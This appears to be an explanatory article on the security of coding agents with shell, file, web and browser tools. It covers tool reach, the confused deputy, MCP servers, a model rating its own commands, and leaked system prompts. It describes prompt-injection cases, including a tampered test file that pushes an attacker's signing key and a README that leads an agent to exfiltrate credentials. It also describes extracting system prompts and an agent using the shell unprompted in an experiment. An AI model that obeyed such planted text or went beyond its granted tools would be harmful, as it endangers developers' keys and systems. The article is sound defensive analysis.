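# Coding assistants with shell and file tools: the security risk and the case for least privilege

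## How does a coding assistant turn text into actions on a computer?

A coding assistant is software that uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to help a programmer write and change code. Early assistants suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Current ones, called coding agents, connect the model to software that lets it carry out whole tasks. They can search a project, edit its files, run commands and, in some cases, operate a web browser. Many coding agents are extensions, or add-ons, for a code editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Others run in a terminal, the window where a developer types commands. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code exist in both forms.

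The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot act on a computer by itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, finds the requests for action in the model's output and either carries them out or refuses them.

### One failing test

Suppose a function that reads dates fails one of its tests. The test feeds in "03/04/2026" and expects 3 April, but the function returns 4 March. The developer asks the agent to fix it.

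The harness puts other text before that sentence when it sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness adds: the vendor's instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's file and network permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current folder. The system prompt is the text that the vendor puts before every conversation. A tool is an action that the harness offers the model, with a name, a description and parameters. The basic tool in Codex is called "shell", and its parameters include a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

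After this input, the model produces a tool call. In the date example, the call names the shell tool and gives the command that runs the tests. The call is only a few lines of structured text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness parses the call, checks it against its rules, may ask the developer for approval, and then starts the test program. The program reports that the expected date was 3 April but the result was 4 March. The harness adds this output to the conversation, under the same identifier as the call, and sends the whole conversation to the model again.

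The model then calls tools to read the file with the date function and the file with the test, and the harness returns their contents. The model makes an edit that swaps day and month, then reruns the tests, which pass. Finally, it writes a message with no tool call, and the harness returns control to the developer. This cycle is called the agent loop. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a nearly identical session, with three rounds of tool calls followed by a closing message. A larger job can chain dozens of calls.

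*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives a notation for one step of the loop. The model reads the transcript so far, *ctx*, and emits a proposal (*t*, **a**) to call tool *t* with arguments **a**. The harness executes the proposal and appends the resulting observation *o* to the transcript, so the next step starts from *ctx* · *o*.

That appended *o* matters for security because it stays in the model's input. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex normally begins with an exact copy of the one before, so a sentence from a file that the agent opened in the second round is still there in the tenth. But when a conversation nears the model's length limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A developer who told the agent an hour ago to leave the billing code alone cannot count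 on the model still having that instruction. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

If the harness blocks a call, it sends Claude a rejection message in place of the result, and Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

### Who acts, and with whose rights

When a coding assistant deletes a file, the model proposes the command as text, the harness runs it, and the operating system allows it. Saying "the AI deleted the file" is fine in everyday conversation, but security analysis has to treat these steps separately. The operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux) normally grants access by user account, so programs the developer starts, including the harness, can open the same files the developer can. Ordinary file permissions are the same whether a person or a language model chose the command.

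The harness can set stricter rules of its own, but they apply only to actions it checks. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes an agent whose file tools stay inside the project's repository, the folder tree that holds its code and history. The agent's shell commands can reach every file, including those outside the repository. Anthropic describes the same gap in Claude Code. In manual mode, the harness asks the developer before a file tool leaves the starting folder, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the developer's account can. Closing the gap requires a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process.

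VS Code runs extensions in a process called the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. The editor has the permissions of the person who opened it, so an extension can read and write files, contact the network and start other programs. Android, by contrast, keeps each third-party app out of files that belong to other apps. Many editor extensions have a legitimate use for broad access because they run compilers, test programs and debuggers, but VS Code gives the same access to extensions that don't need it.

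Microsoft's marketplace scans each extension package for malware and runs it on an isolated machine, and since release 1.97 VS Code has asked users whether they trust a new publisher. These measures affect which extensions get installed, but do not limit what an extension can do after that.

None of this depends on the editor. Bolin notes that Codex's command-line program, cloud version and VS Code extension all use the same harness, and GitLab gives a single warning for both editor extensions and command-line tools. When GitLab's agents run locally, they run outside a container, can make network requests, and can read all the environment variables of the developer's shell session except three GitLab tokens. Environment variables are named settings that programs inherit when they start, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says Claude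 Code can help with "anything you can do from the command line", and the security exposure is roughly as broad.

### Text that the model takes for an order

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports an experiment in which Riley Goodside asked an early OpenAI model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and the model followed it.

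SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the surname as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. It points out that a model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the tokens before it. The request, system prompt and file contents reach the model as one stream.

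Vendors label each piece of the model's input with a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority for Codex as system, developer, user, assistant. But a model has to learn what these labels mean in training, and it learns imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. Its own experiments suggest that style is part of the reason, because the model gives text that reads like its private reasoning the same authority as that reasoning, even when the text comes from outside. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) treats the ranking of instructions as a training objective, not a guarantee of the architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise considers delimiters and written warnings useful practice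 but not a hard boundary.

Better training helps, and David C grants that marking external text makes an attack harder, but how far this can go is an open question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation inside the model. This rests on a long run of broken defences, which is strong evidence but not proof. Coding adds another difficulty, because an agent often *should* follow instructions it finds. If the project's documentation explains how to run the date tests, the agent has to follow it, and a filter that removed every instruction from every file would remove that one too.

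What a designer can do is decide in advance which inputs have the standing to direct the agent. The line between those inputs and the rest is the trust boundary. Bouras and colleagues put three things on the trusted side: the user's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings. Everything that comes from the repository or from a command's output falls on the other side. For the date task that includes

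- the project's README and other documentation
- instruction files written for agents, such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, and "skill" files with reusable prompts
- comments inside the source code
- whatever the test program prints

and, if the agent looks up a date format online, web pages. The instruction files are the awkward case. They exist to direct the agent, and any contributor to the repository can change them. The model's own tool calls also count as untrusted in this scheme, since the model has read material from both sides of the line.

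### The confused deputy

The harm that injected text can do depends on what the harness can do. The harness can usually do a lot because it has ambient authority, which means that it holds the rights of whoever runs it and can act on a resource just by naming it. The date task needed access to only one project, but the process that ran the tests could also have opened the developer's private keys, even though nobody had chosen to grant that access for the task.

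*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of where this leads, an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code for the machine, collected usage statistics in a file in its own system directory. To let it write this file, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to anything in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler's licence covered it, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

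Hardy looked for a bug in the compiler and found none. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Checking file names did not solve the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was to give a program permission for a particular file instead of just the file's name. This idea is closely related to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its current task needs.

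A harness is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts with the developer's rights on files and commands that the model names. Bouras and colleagues give an example close to the date task. While an agent is repairing failing tests, a tampered test file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the source code needs the new one, which is the attacker's. A rule that flags secret files or suspicious downloads would not catch this, because editing source code is the agent's job. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes a coding agent that follows commands planted in a README and sends credentials out of its container. Goel observes, much as Hardy did, that the attacker needs no software vulnerability.

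If anything, a language model is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a better operating system could have given each its own permission. A model has no such division between the developer's request and a stranger's comment. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do, because they cannot rule the confusion out.

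### Where harm starts

A model's mistakes can cause harm even without an attacker's planted instructions. An agent asked to make the date test pass might delete the test. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists incorrect output and misunderstood intent separately from prompt injection for this reason. In an experiment by Goel, an agent built on GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI has since replaced, used the shell in four of ten runs on a task that needed only plain file tools. This happened without outside prompting, but such a small test of one purpose-built agent can't show how common it is in commercial products. A model might also pursue aims that its user does not share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not propose a fix for that, but argues that limits on an agent's actions should work the same whether a harmful action results from manipulation, error or a misaligned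 objective.

A tampered extension or plugin contains hostile program code, which may do harm without involving the model. Hardy mentioned this case in passing as the companion problem, in which a Trojan horse abuses the authority it gets from the person who runs it. Many parts of a coding agent could contain a Trojan horse. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that extensions, plugins, skills, hooks (scripts that run at set points in the loop) and MCP servers (separate programs that supply extra tools) can all contain code that runs on the developer's machine. Before most of these existed, *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) examined a large collection of VS Code extensions and found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of them, including leaks of code and personal data as well as threats to the development environment.

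A well-made harness can refuse a bad tool call whether an attacker or a mistake produced it. The same check can't protect against a tampered extension that contains the harness, because the attacker can remove the check. Protection then has to come from outside the extension, through inspection before anyone installs it or through limits that the operating system enforces.

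## Which tools do these assistants have, and what does each allow?

How precisely a harness can refuse an action depends on the tools it offers the model. Cline is a good product to examine because its code is open and its documentation names every built-in tool. It began in 2024 as a VS Code extension, and more than 11 million developers have installed it. Its makers replaced the harness in 2026 and reported that the rollout had reached 100% by 23 August, so many older descriptions give outdated tool names.

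### Cline's own tools

Cline's *Tools* lists nine tools. To repair the failing date test, the agent would use `search_codebase` to find the date function, `read_files` to open it and its test, `editor` to swap day and month, `run_commands` to run the tests and `submit_and_exit` to deliver its answer. It could also use `fetch_web_content` to look up a date format, `ask_question` to ask the developer a question, or `skills` to load a reusable prompt. The ninth tool, `apply_patch`, is another way to edit. The model lists the lines to remove and add. According to Cline, OpenAI's models get `apply_patch` by default and other models get `editor`. In Plan mode, where the agent works out an approach before changing anything, the agent has neither editing tool.

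The previous set had more tools, with narrower jobs. PromptHub's *Cline System Prompt*, a copy of an earlier version of the prompt, lists their parameters. `write_to_file` took a path and the complete new content, and overwrote any existing file. `replace_in_file` took a path and pairs of text blocks, one to find and one to replace it. `search_files` took a folder, a search pattern and an optional filter on file names. `execute_command` took a command and a flag called `requires_approval`. The prompt directed the model to make sure that a command contained no harmful instructions, but the command parameter itself accepted any text.

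The format of the calls changed too. The old harness parsed tool calls from tags in the model's text, which suited the models of 2024, but current models are trained to make calls in their own format. When about half of its users had each version, Cline found that the agent made three mistakes in a row in 6.34% of tasks with the old version and 0.62% with the new one. The new version is much more reliable, but correct formatting doesn't limit the damage a command can do.

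### Tools from outside servers

An agent can also gain tools beyond its built-in ones. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format through which separate programs, called MCP servers, can supply tools to any agent that supports it. When an agent connects to a server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema specifying the arguments it accepts. The harness puts these tools in the model's input beside the built-in ones. If the model calls one, the harness passes the arguments to the server, which does the work and returns the result. The old Cline prompt gives the example of a weather server whose forecast tool takes a city and a number of days.

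The protocol sets no limit on what a tool may do. The README in Cline's repository suggests one server that fetches tickets from the issue tracker Jira and another that starts rented machines in Amazon's cloud. The harness has access to the tool's name and arguments, so it can refuse a call, but it can't monitor what the server does after the server accepts one.

A server can run on the developer's own machine or remotely. Agent Safehouse's *Cline* (2026), an outside reading of the source code of version 3.58, reports that Cline starts a local server as a separate process and contacts a remote one over the web. That version, from before the migration, had no sandbox, so a local server ran with the developer's full rights.

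Servers often have their own rights too. According to the old prompt, a server cannot request a login while it is running, so the developer has to supply its passwords and access tokens in advance through environment variables. A ticket server therefore has its token available for every call, whether the call came from the developer's request or from a sentence in a stranger's bug report. Similarly, Hardy's compiler always had permission to write to the system directory.

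Tool descriptions also need care, because the server's author writes them and they go straight into the model's input. Someone could use them to mislead the model before any tool runs.

According to its README, Cline can also create and install a new server when a developer asks it to "add a tool". A security review of only the built-in tools therefore doesn't cover everything the agent can do.

### The same four effects in other products

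Claude Code has many more tools than Cline, but most of the important ones are similar to Cline's. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob` for opening and finding files, `Edit` for changing them and `Bash` for running shell commands. `Monitor` runs a command in the background and sends each line of its output to the model. `Artifact` publishes a page on Anthropic's site, which the user can share by public link.

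Kiro, from Amazon Web Services, has tools to read, search and write files, run shell commands, and search and fetch from the web. Kiro's *Built-in tools* also lists a separate tool for AWS commands, which act on cloud servers and data instead of the developer's laptop. GitLab's assistant, Duo, has a separate tool for deleting files. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a proposal for saving the user's decisions, groups `deleteFile` with `runCommand`, `writeFile` and `editFile` as tools that need approval for each call. GitHub Copilot's agents in VS Code and the agent in the Zed editor also combine file tools with a terminal and web access.

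A tool's effect matters more than its name. The table below sorts the tools of Cline and Claude Code by four effects: reading, writing, executing and using the network. The last column gives the settings that Cline's *Auto Approve* recommends for Cline, and the behaviour in manual mode for Claude Code.

| Effect | Tools | Furthest reach | Can the user undo it? | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
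| Read | Cline: `read_files`, `search_codebase`. Claude Code: `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob` | Any file the developer's account can open, including private keys | Nothing on disk changes, but the model has already received the contents | Both run these without asking inside the project; Claude Code asks outside it |
| Write | Cline: `editor`, `apply_patch`. Claude Code: `Edit`, `NotebookEdit` | Any file the account can change, including scripts that other programs will run | Usually yes inside the project, through snapshots or version control; often no elsewhere | Both ask |
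| Execute | Cline: `run_commands`. Claude Code: `Bash`, `Monitor` | Everything the account can do, including all the effects in the rows above and below | Depends on the command | Both ask, though Claude Code exempts a built-in set of read-only commands |
| Network | Cline: `fetch_web_content`. Claude Code: its link to the Chrome browser | Any address within reach and, in a logged-in browser, the user's online accounts | No, once data has left or a website has acted | Cline asks |
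| Any of these | Tools from MCP servers | Whatever the server's code and credentials allow | Depends on the server | Cline asks |

Vendors change these defaults, and one company's products can treat the same tool differently. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, where a classifier that evaluates tool calls answers most of the prompts a user would otherwise see. Cline publishes its harness as an open-source software development kit (SDK) for building agents. Cline's *Permission Handling* warns that any tool without a stated policy is enabled and runs without approval. Under the Cline extension's recommended settings, `run_commands` would wait for the user's approval, but an agent built with the SDK would run it immediately if the programmer hadn't set a policy for it.

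The column on undoing deserves some caution. Cline takes a snapshot of the project folder at each step, called a checkpoint, and the developer can go back to any of them. This works well for a bad edit to the date function, but it can't restore a file outside the folder or a deleted database row, or recall a sent email. Reading also carries a risk, even though it changes no files, because a password that the model has read can appear in any later call, including one that uses the network.

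In its sample code, Cline suggests automatically approving "read-only" tools, a group that includes both `read_files` and `fetch_web_content`. But fetching a page sends a request to whoever owns it, and the address in that request can contain information. This is easy to miss because, from the developer's point of view, the tool only reads the page. An agent with those settings could read a private file and send part of it to a stranger without asking for confirmation.

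### Why the shell is different in kind

A shell command can do what all the other tools do. It can print the date function, rewrite it, search the project, download a page or start a browser. A little notation makes the consequence exact. Write *R*(*t*) for the set of effects that tool *t* can have on the computer. The reach of the whole agent is the union of these sets over all its tools:

*R*(agent) = *R*(files) ∪ *R*(web) ∪ *R*(shell)

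If the shell is unrestricted and runs under the same account as the file tools, *R*(shell) contains *R*(files). Confining the file tools to one folder, or removing them, shrinks *R*(files) but leaves the union of the two unchanged.

Cline used to let developers list private files in a file called `.clineignore`, which Agent Safehouse counted among the product's safety mechanisms in February 2026. Cline's *Deprecations* now announces the feature's removal, "to avoid creating a false sense of security". The list only controlled which files Cline loaded automatically into the model's input, and shell commands could still open the listed files. Cline offers a plugin as a replacement, but warns that it also blocks the file tools but not the shell.

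The shell is also harder to check. `read_files` takes a path, and the harness can work out whether that path lies inside the project. `run_commands` takes code, and no general procedure can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. You can tell little about a command's effect from its name. Cline's sample code for approvals counts `cat` and `find` as non-destructive, but `cat` can print a private key, and `find` has options that delete the files it finds or start another program.

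Some commands run instructions stored in a separate file. `npm test`, a common way to test a JavaScript project, runs whatever command is listed for it in the project's settings file. Anyone who can edit that file, possibly including the agent, can change what `npm test` runs. Editing files can lead to running code in other ways too. Agent Safehouse found that Cline 3.58 ran hook scripts from a folder inside the project and reloaded its list of MCP servers whenever the file containing that list changed.

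Users of Claude Code can save rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules allow arbitrary code execution, meaning the assistant can run any program. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops the saved rules known to allow this, including blanket shell access, open-ended rules for interpreters such as Python, and the "run" commands of package managers. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of rules to drop "will inevitably be incomplete".

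The agent needs the shell to check whether its work is any good. In *System Prompt Advanced*, a chapter of Cline's course for new users, the agent adds a login page to a website. After writing the code, it runs a build in the terminal and reads the error messages, which reveal missing packages and other faults that nobody would notice from the code alone. An agent that could edit the date function but not run its test would have to return the job unfinished.

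Limits on file tools still have some value. They catch mistakes, such as an edit to a file with the same name in the wrong folder, and they give the developer a readable list of changes. The old Cline prompt told the model to prefer the tool for listing files over the equivalent shell command, and models often follow such advice, but not always. In Goel's experiment, the agent used a shell that its task did not require. A limit on file tools can protect a file from an attacker only if something also limits the shell.

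### What a browser adds

A fetching tool returns the text of a page, while a browser tool lets the agent interact with the page. Cline's older browser tool, `browser_action`, could open an address, click at a point on the screen, type, scroll and close the browser. After each action except closing, the harness sent the model a screenshot and any new messages from the browser's console, where page errors appear. Cline's *Browser Automation* recommends using a browser tool to test a web application on the developer's own machine and to fill in forms. Cline's current list of built-in tools includes `fetch_web_content` but no browser tool, though an MCP server can supply one.

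Web pages are untrusted input however the agent gets them, but a browser adds to the risk because text inside a picture or an advertisement can reach the model through the screenshot. The old prompt also listed the address of a file on disk as a valid starting point, so the browser could display local files too.

The bigger change is that the agent can act with the user's rights on websites where the user is logged in. When somebody logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and the browser sends it back with every later request. If an agent clicks a button in that browser, the browser sends the same cookie, so the website ordinarily can't tell the agent's click from the user's. This is another case of ambient authority, but it covers accounts on other companies' servers, which file permissions on the developer's laptop don't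 protect.

Which browser the agent gets therefore matters a great deal. Agent Safehouse found that Cline 3.58 normally used a separate Chrome profile, which keeps its own cookies and so starts out logged in to nothing. Since version 3.10, however, Cline had also let developers connect it to their everyday Chrome, and advertised access to their existing logins as a benefit. Claude Code offers a similar connection, which Anthropic says lets it work with Gmail, Google Docs, Notion or any other web application the user has logged in to, without an API connector. An API is an interface that a service provides for other programs. API access is often granted through a token limited to particular actions, such as reading a calendar, whereas a logged-in session usually lets the agent do everything the user can do on the site.

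Tasks that need only a page of documentation can use tools with much less access. Cline's *Web Tools* describes search and fetch tools that send the request to Cline's servers, which retrieve the page and return the result. Requests made from there have no access to the cookies in the developer's browser, so the agent can't click a button in the developer's email account. The returned page may still contain a prompt injection, and the request still reveals some information to whoever receives it.

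### When the model rates its own commands

Cline's `requires_approval` flag is meant to interrupt the developer less often. The model had to set it to true or false each time it proposed a command with the old `execute_command` tool. The prompt told the model to choose true for installing packages, deleting or overwriting files, changing system settings and using the network, and false for reading files, building the project or starting a development server. `run_commands` has since replaced the old tool, but Cline's documentation still describes the flag and confirms that it isn't based on a fixed list of permitted commands.

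The flag's effect depends on the user's settings. If auto-approval for commands is off, Cline asks about every command, whatever the flag says. If "Execute safe commands" is on, a command marked false runs at once and a command marked true waits for approval. If "Execute all commands" is also on, both kinds run without approval. YOLO mode does the same and also approves every other kind of action. The model's marking therefore determines whether Cline asks for approval only when "Execute safe commands" is the only one of these settings switched on. A careful user in a hurry would probably pick that configuration.

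The flag helps somewhat in that configuration. A model can generally identify a command that deletes a folder, and if it marks the command accordingly, the developer can reject it before it runs.

The trouble comes when the model has misunderstood the situation, because the same model, with the same text in front of it, produces both the command and the rating. Suppose that *H* is the event that it proposes a harmful command, and *S* the event that it marks the command as safe. The chance that a harmful command runs unseen is

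*P*(*H* and *S*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*S* | *H*)

A vendor might test the flag on a list of dangerous commands and find that the model marks only one in a hundred as safe. That 0.01 would not be a reliable estimate of *P*(*S* | *H*) during an attack, because nobody was trying to deceive the model in the test. In a successful prompt injection, the model proposes the command because it has been given a false account of the command's purpose, such as a routine step in building the project. The same false account can lead the model to mark the command as safe, so *P*(*S* | *H*) could be close to 1. An attacker can also target the flag directly, since the rules for setting it are in a public prompt.

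An honest and attentive model can get the rating wrong as well. Cline's documentation gives `npm test` and `npm run build` as examples of commands that the model commonly treats as safe. Anthropic drops saved rules for package managers in auto mode because of commands like these. Anthropic's choice is more secure, since such commands run whatever the project's files specify. Cline's choice is still understandable, because coding agents run tests and builds constantly and it would be tiresome to approve each one.

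The flag also has no effect unless the harness acts on it. Google's coding agent Antigravity has a similar parameter, `SafeToAutoRun`. In a post on Google's developer forum, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, a user reports searching the application's code and finding nothing that reads the parameter. This was one person's search through compressed code, and the user acknowledges that another layer of the product may handle it.

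A check is independent of the model if text that misleads the model does not change the check. Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands is independent in one respect, because the set is part of the harness and a README cannot add commands to it.

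## What do leaked system prompts give an attacker?

Cline keeps its prompts in a public repository, so anyone can read the rules its old prompt gave the model for rating its own commands. Many other companies treat their prompts as private, but much of that text is public too. Security specialists disagree about how much this matters. Vendors should try hard to hide their prompts if attackers need the exact wording. Otherwise, they would do better to build limits that still work when everyone knows about them.

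### Where the published prompts come from

The best-known collection is `system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools`, a GitHub repository that Lucas Valbuena maintains. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates it to 5 March 2025 and recorded 4,578 stars (user bookmarks) three days later. Galstian (2026), in *The Repo With 142k Stars Collecting Every AI Coding Tool's System Prompt*, counted about 142,000 stars in July 2026. The collection then held prompts, tool definitions and model settings from more than 25 products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Devin and Claude Code. In mid-November, Trendshift's tracking page, *x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools*, showed 144,700 stars and 35,500 forks. Forks are copies under other users' accounts, so no vendor can realistically take the text back.

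The collection's stars measure interest rather than accuracy. Galstian, who writes for Augment Code, a company whose own tool definitions are in the collection, advises readers to treat each file as a dated snapshot. The Cursor prompt, for example, was from November 2025. An attacker who relied on an old Cline prompt would target tools that Cline has since replaced. The collection's README warns AI start-ups that hackers may target exposed prompts, then recommends a service that looks for such leaks. The copy of the README at CNB's *system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools* (2025) discloses that Valbuena owns the service.

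The collection includes open-source prompts as well as leaked ones. Its description ends a long list of products with "And other Open Sourced". Cline's prompts and tool definitions are open source, as Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) notes. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of three vendors' prompts, took OpenAI's Codex prompt from a text file in the public repository. Google's prompt for its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, was also open, but the researchers had to write a small program to assemble it from pieces. They got the Claude Code prompt from the package that users download. It was 1,490 lines long, compared with 298 for Codex and 245 for Gemini CLI.

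Anthropic accidentally disclosed much more in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which included a source map, a file from which a reader can reconstruct a program's original code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on 31 March 2026. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 512,000 lines of code and over 40,000 forks before Anthropic withdrew the package. The leak included system prompts, as Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) notes, but most of the code belonged to the harness. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data.

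Even if a vendor never made such a mistake, an attacker could still extract its prompt from the model. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering complete or nearly complete system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested. In its controlled experiments, a written instruction to keep the prompt secret gave little protection.

### What a reader learns from them

Parts of a tool definition are hardly secret. Cline and Anthropic list their tools in their manuals, and anyone could guess that a coding agent has a shell. Parameters are harder to guess. An outsider would probably not expect a shell tool to have a parameter like Cline's `requires_approval`, which lets the model influence whether the developer sees a command before it runs.

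SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a case in which an attacker obtains only the tool definitions. No password leaks and no rule fails, but the attacker learns the tools' names and parameters and can target them in later prompt injections.

A leaked prompt can also show where the user may be asked for approval. *PEEK* (2026) reproduces the opening of the Codex prompt, which covers running terminal commands and applying patches. It says the model can ask the harness to send a call to the user for approval, "depending on how this specific run is configured". An attacker learns from this that Codex has an approval step, but not whether a particular developer has turned it on. A vendor's standard prompt also doesn't include the developer's saved rules, extra MCP servers or current task. An attacker can guess some of these details reasonably well from documented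 defaults, because many people never change them.

The most useful part of a leaked prompt for an attacker may be the ordinary prose that tells the model what to avoid or check first. The harness also enforces some of these rules, but others are only requests to the model, and the prompt alone often doesn't show which are which. The ban on harmful commands in Cline's old prompt, for example, was only a request. Someone who has the harness code can look for a check that enforces each rule, and any rule without one depends entirely on the model.

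A leak of harness code is more serious than a leak of a prompt, but most of the major products already make their harness code public. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and relied on a circulated snapshot only for Claude Code. Their safety mechanisms varied widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, limits cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Attackers choosing a target and companies choosing a product can both make the same comparison.

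### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, states in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt is not a secret and that developers should not use it as a security control. It reasons that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the product and observing its answers. It adds that if disclosure leads to a breach, there was already a more basic fault, such as a password in the prompt or a permission check that the developers had left to the model.

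OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who persuades the chatbot to ignore the limit can transfer more, unless the payment system also enforces it. With that check in place, the bank could safely make the limit public.

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, disagrees with much of this. Its researchers began an audit of Cline by obtaining the system prompt, and concluded that knowing it had materially helped them. They argue that probing from outside reveals roughly what a rule is but not its exact conditions, and that the exact wording lets an attacker look for contradictions and loopholes. They also reject the separation between the prompt and the security faults "underneath" it. In a real product, the prompt affects which tools the model calls and when, so it is part of the enforcement, whether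 or not it should be.

That last point is a fair description of many products, and it doesn't contradict OWASP's advice. Mindgard describes how vendors use prompts, while OWASP describes how they ought to. The factual disagreement is about how much the wording adds to an attacker's chances. Let *B* be the event that an attack succeeds and *K* the event that the attacker has read the prompt. Keeping the prompt secret is then worth

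*P*(*B* | *K*) − *P*(*B* | not *K*)

Mindgard's researchers have attacked enough systems for their experience to count as evidence, and it suggests that having the system prompt can help an attacker substantially. Their audit of Cline can't be used to measure how much, because they had the prompt from the beginning, along with the harness code, which is open source. Measuring this properly would require two equally skilled teams attacking the same agent, with only one team given the prompt.

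Suppose Mindgard is right and knowing the prompt helps an attacker a lot. To use invented figures, say a planted text succeeds against one developer in 20 when the attacker knows the prompt and one in 200 otherwise. If the text reaches 1,000 developers, the attacker can expect 50 successes with the prompt and 5 without it. Keeping the prompt secret therefore prevents nine-tenths of the successful attacks, which is worthwhile. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success without the prompt is still 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99%. At a company whose developers all have access to the same production server, one success could be enough to expose that server.

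Open-source agents are another argument against relying on secrecy. Anyone can read in Cline, Codex and Gemini CLI the kind of information that other vendors try to keep private, so the security of these agents can't depend on hiding it. Publication may not be harmless, since an attacker can study Cline's prompt as easily as a stolen one, but it also lets outsiders find and report faults, as Mindgard did with Cline before publishing its findings. A vendor with a private prompt gets less of that help, and a packaging error may still expose the prompt.

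After the Claude Code leak, VentureBeat warned that attackers could study how the code handles hooks and MCP servers, then design malicious repositories to exploit it. The warning is plausible, since knowing exactly when a check runs could reveal an action that happens before it. Recovering the leaked copies would not have solved that problem. The fault would be in the harness, and the lasting fix is to move the check so that it runs before the action.

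### Assume that the attacker has read the manual

Cryptographers answered a similar question in the 19th century, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". If security depended on keeping the design secret, one captured machine or talkative employee could expose everyone who uses the cipher. A key is short and easy to replace, and each pair of correspondents can have their own.

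For a coding agent, the equivalents of a cipher's keys are passwords and access tokens, which belong outside the model's input. The standard system prompt resembles the cipher's design, because many customers share the same text. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a vendor to publish its prompt. The vendor may keep it private to protect its work from competitors or to delay attackers, but it shouldn't treat that privacy as a reason the product is safe.

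A good cipher has withstood years of attack by people who knew exactly how it worked. No language model has a comparable record of following written rules under attack, and each new model has to be tested again. Publishing a prompt therefore doesn't make an agent secure in the way that open review can strengthen a cipher. Security decisions have to move to software that people can test instead.

The new edition of OWASP's list, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), replaces System Prompt Leakage with a broader category, Hidden Context Exposure. According to SC Media, this category includes developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas. The inclusion of tool schemas is important for coding agents because a list of tools can be more useful to an attacker than instructions about tone and formatting.

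The new edition also partly agrees with Mindgard's position. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP now treats exposure as an amplifier of other risks, because an attacker who knows the rules can write a more precise prompt injection, and one who knows the tool schemas has more to misuse. The severity of exposure ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and what it can lead to. The design advice is as strict as before. Developers should work "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", keep secrets out of it, and never make it the only thing that enforces a permission.

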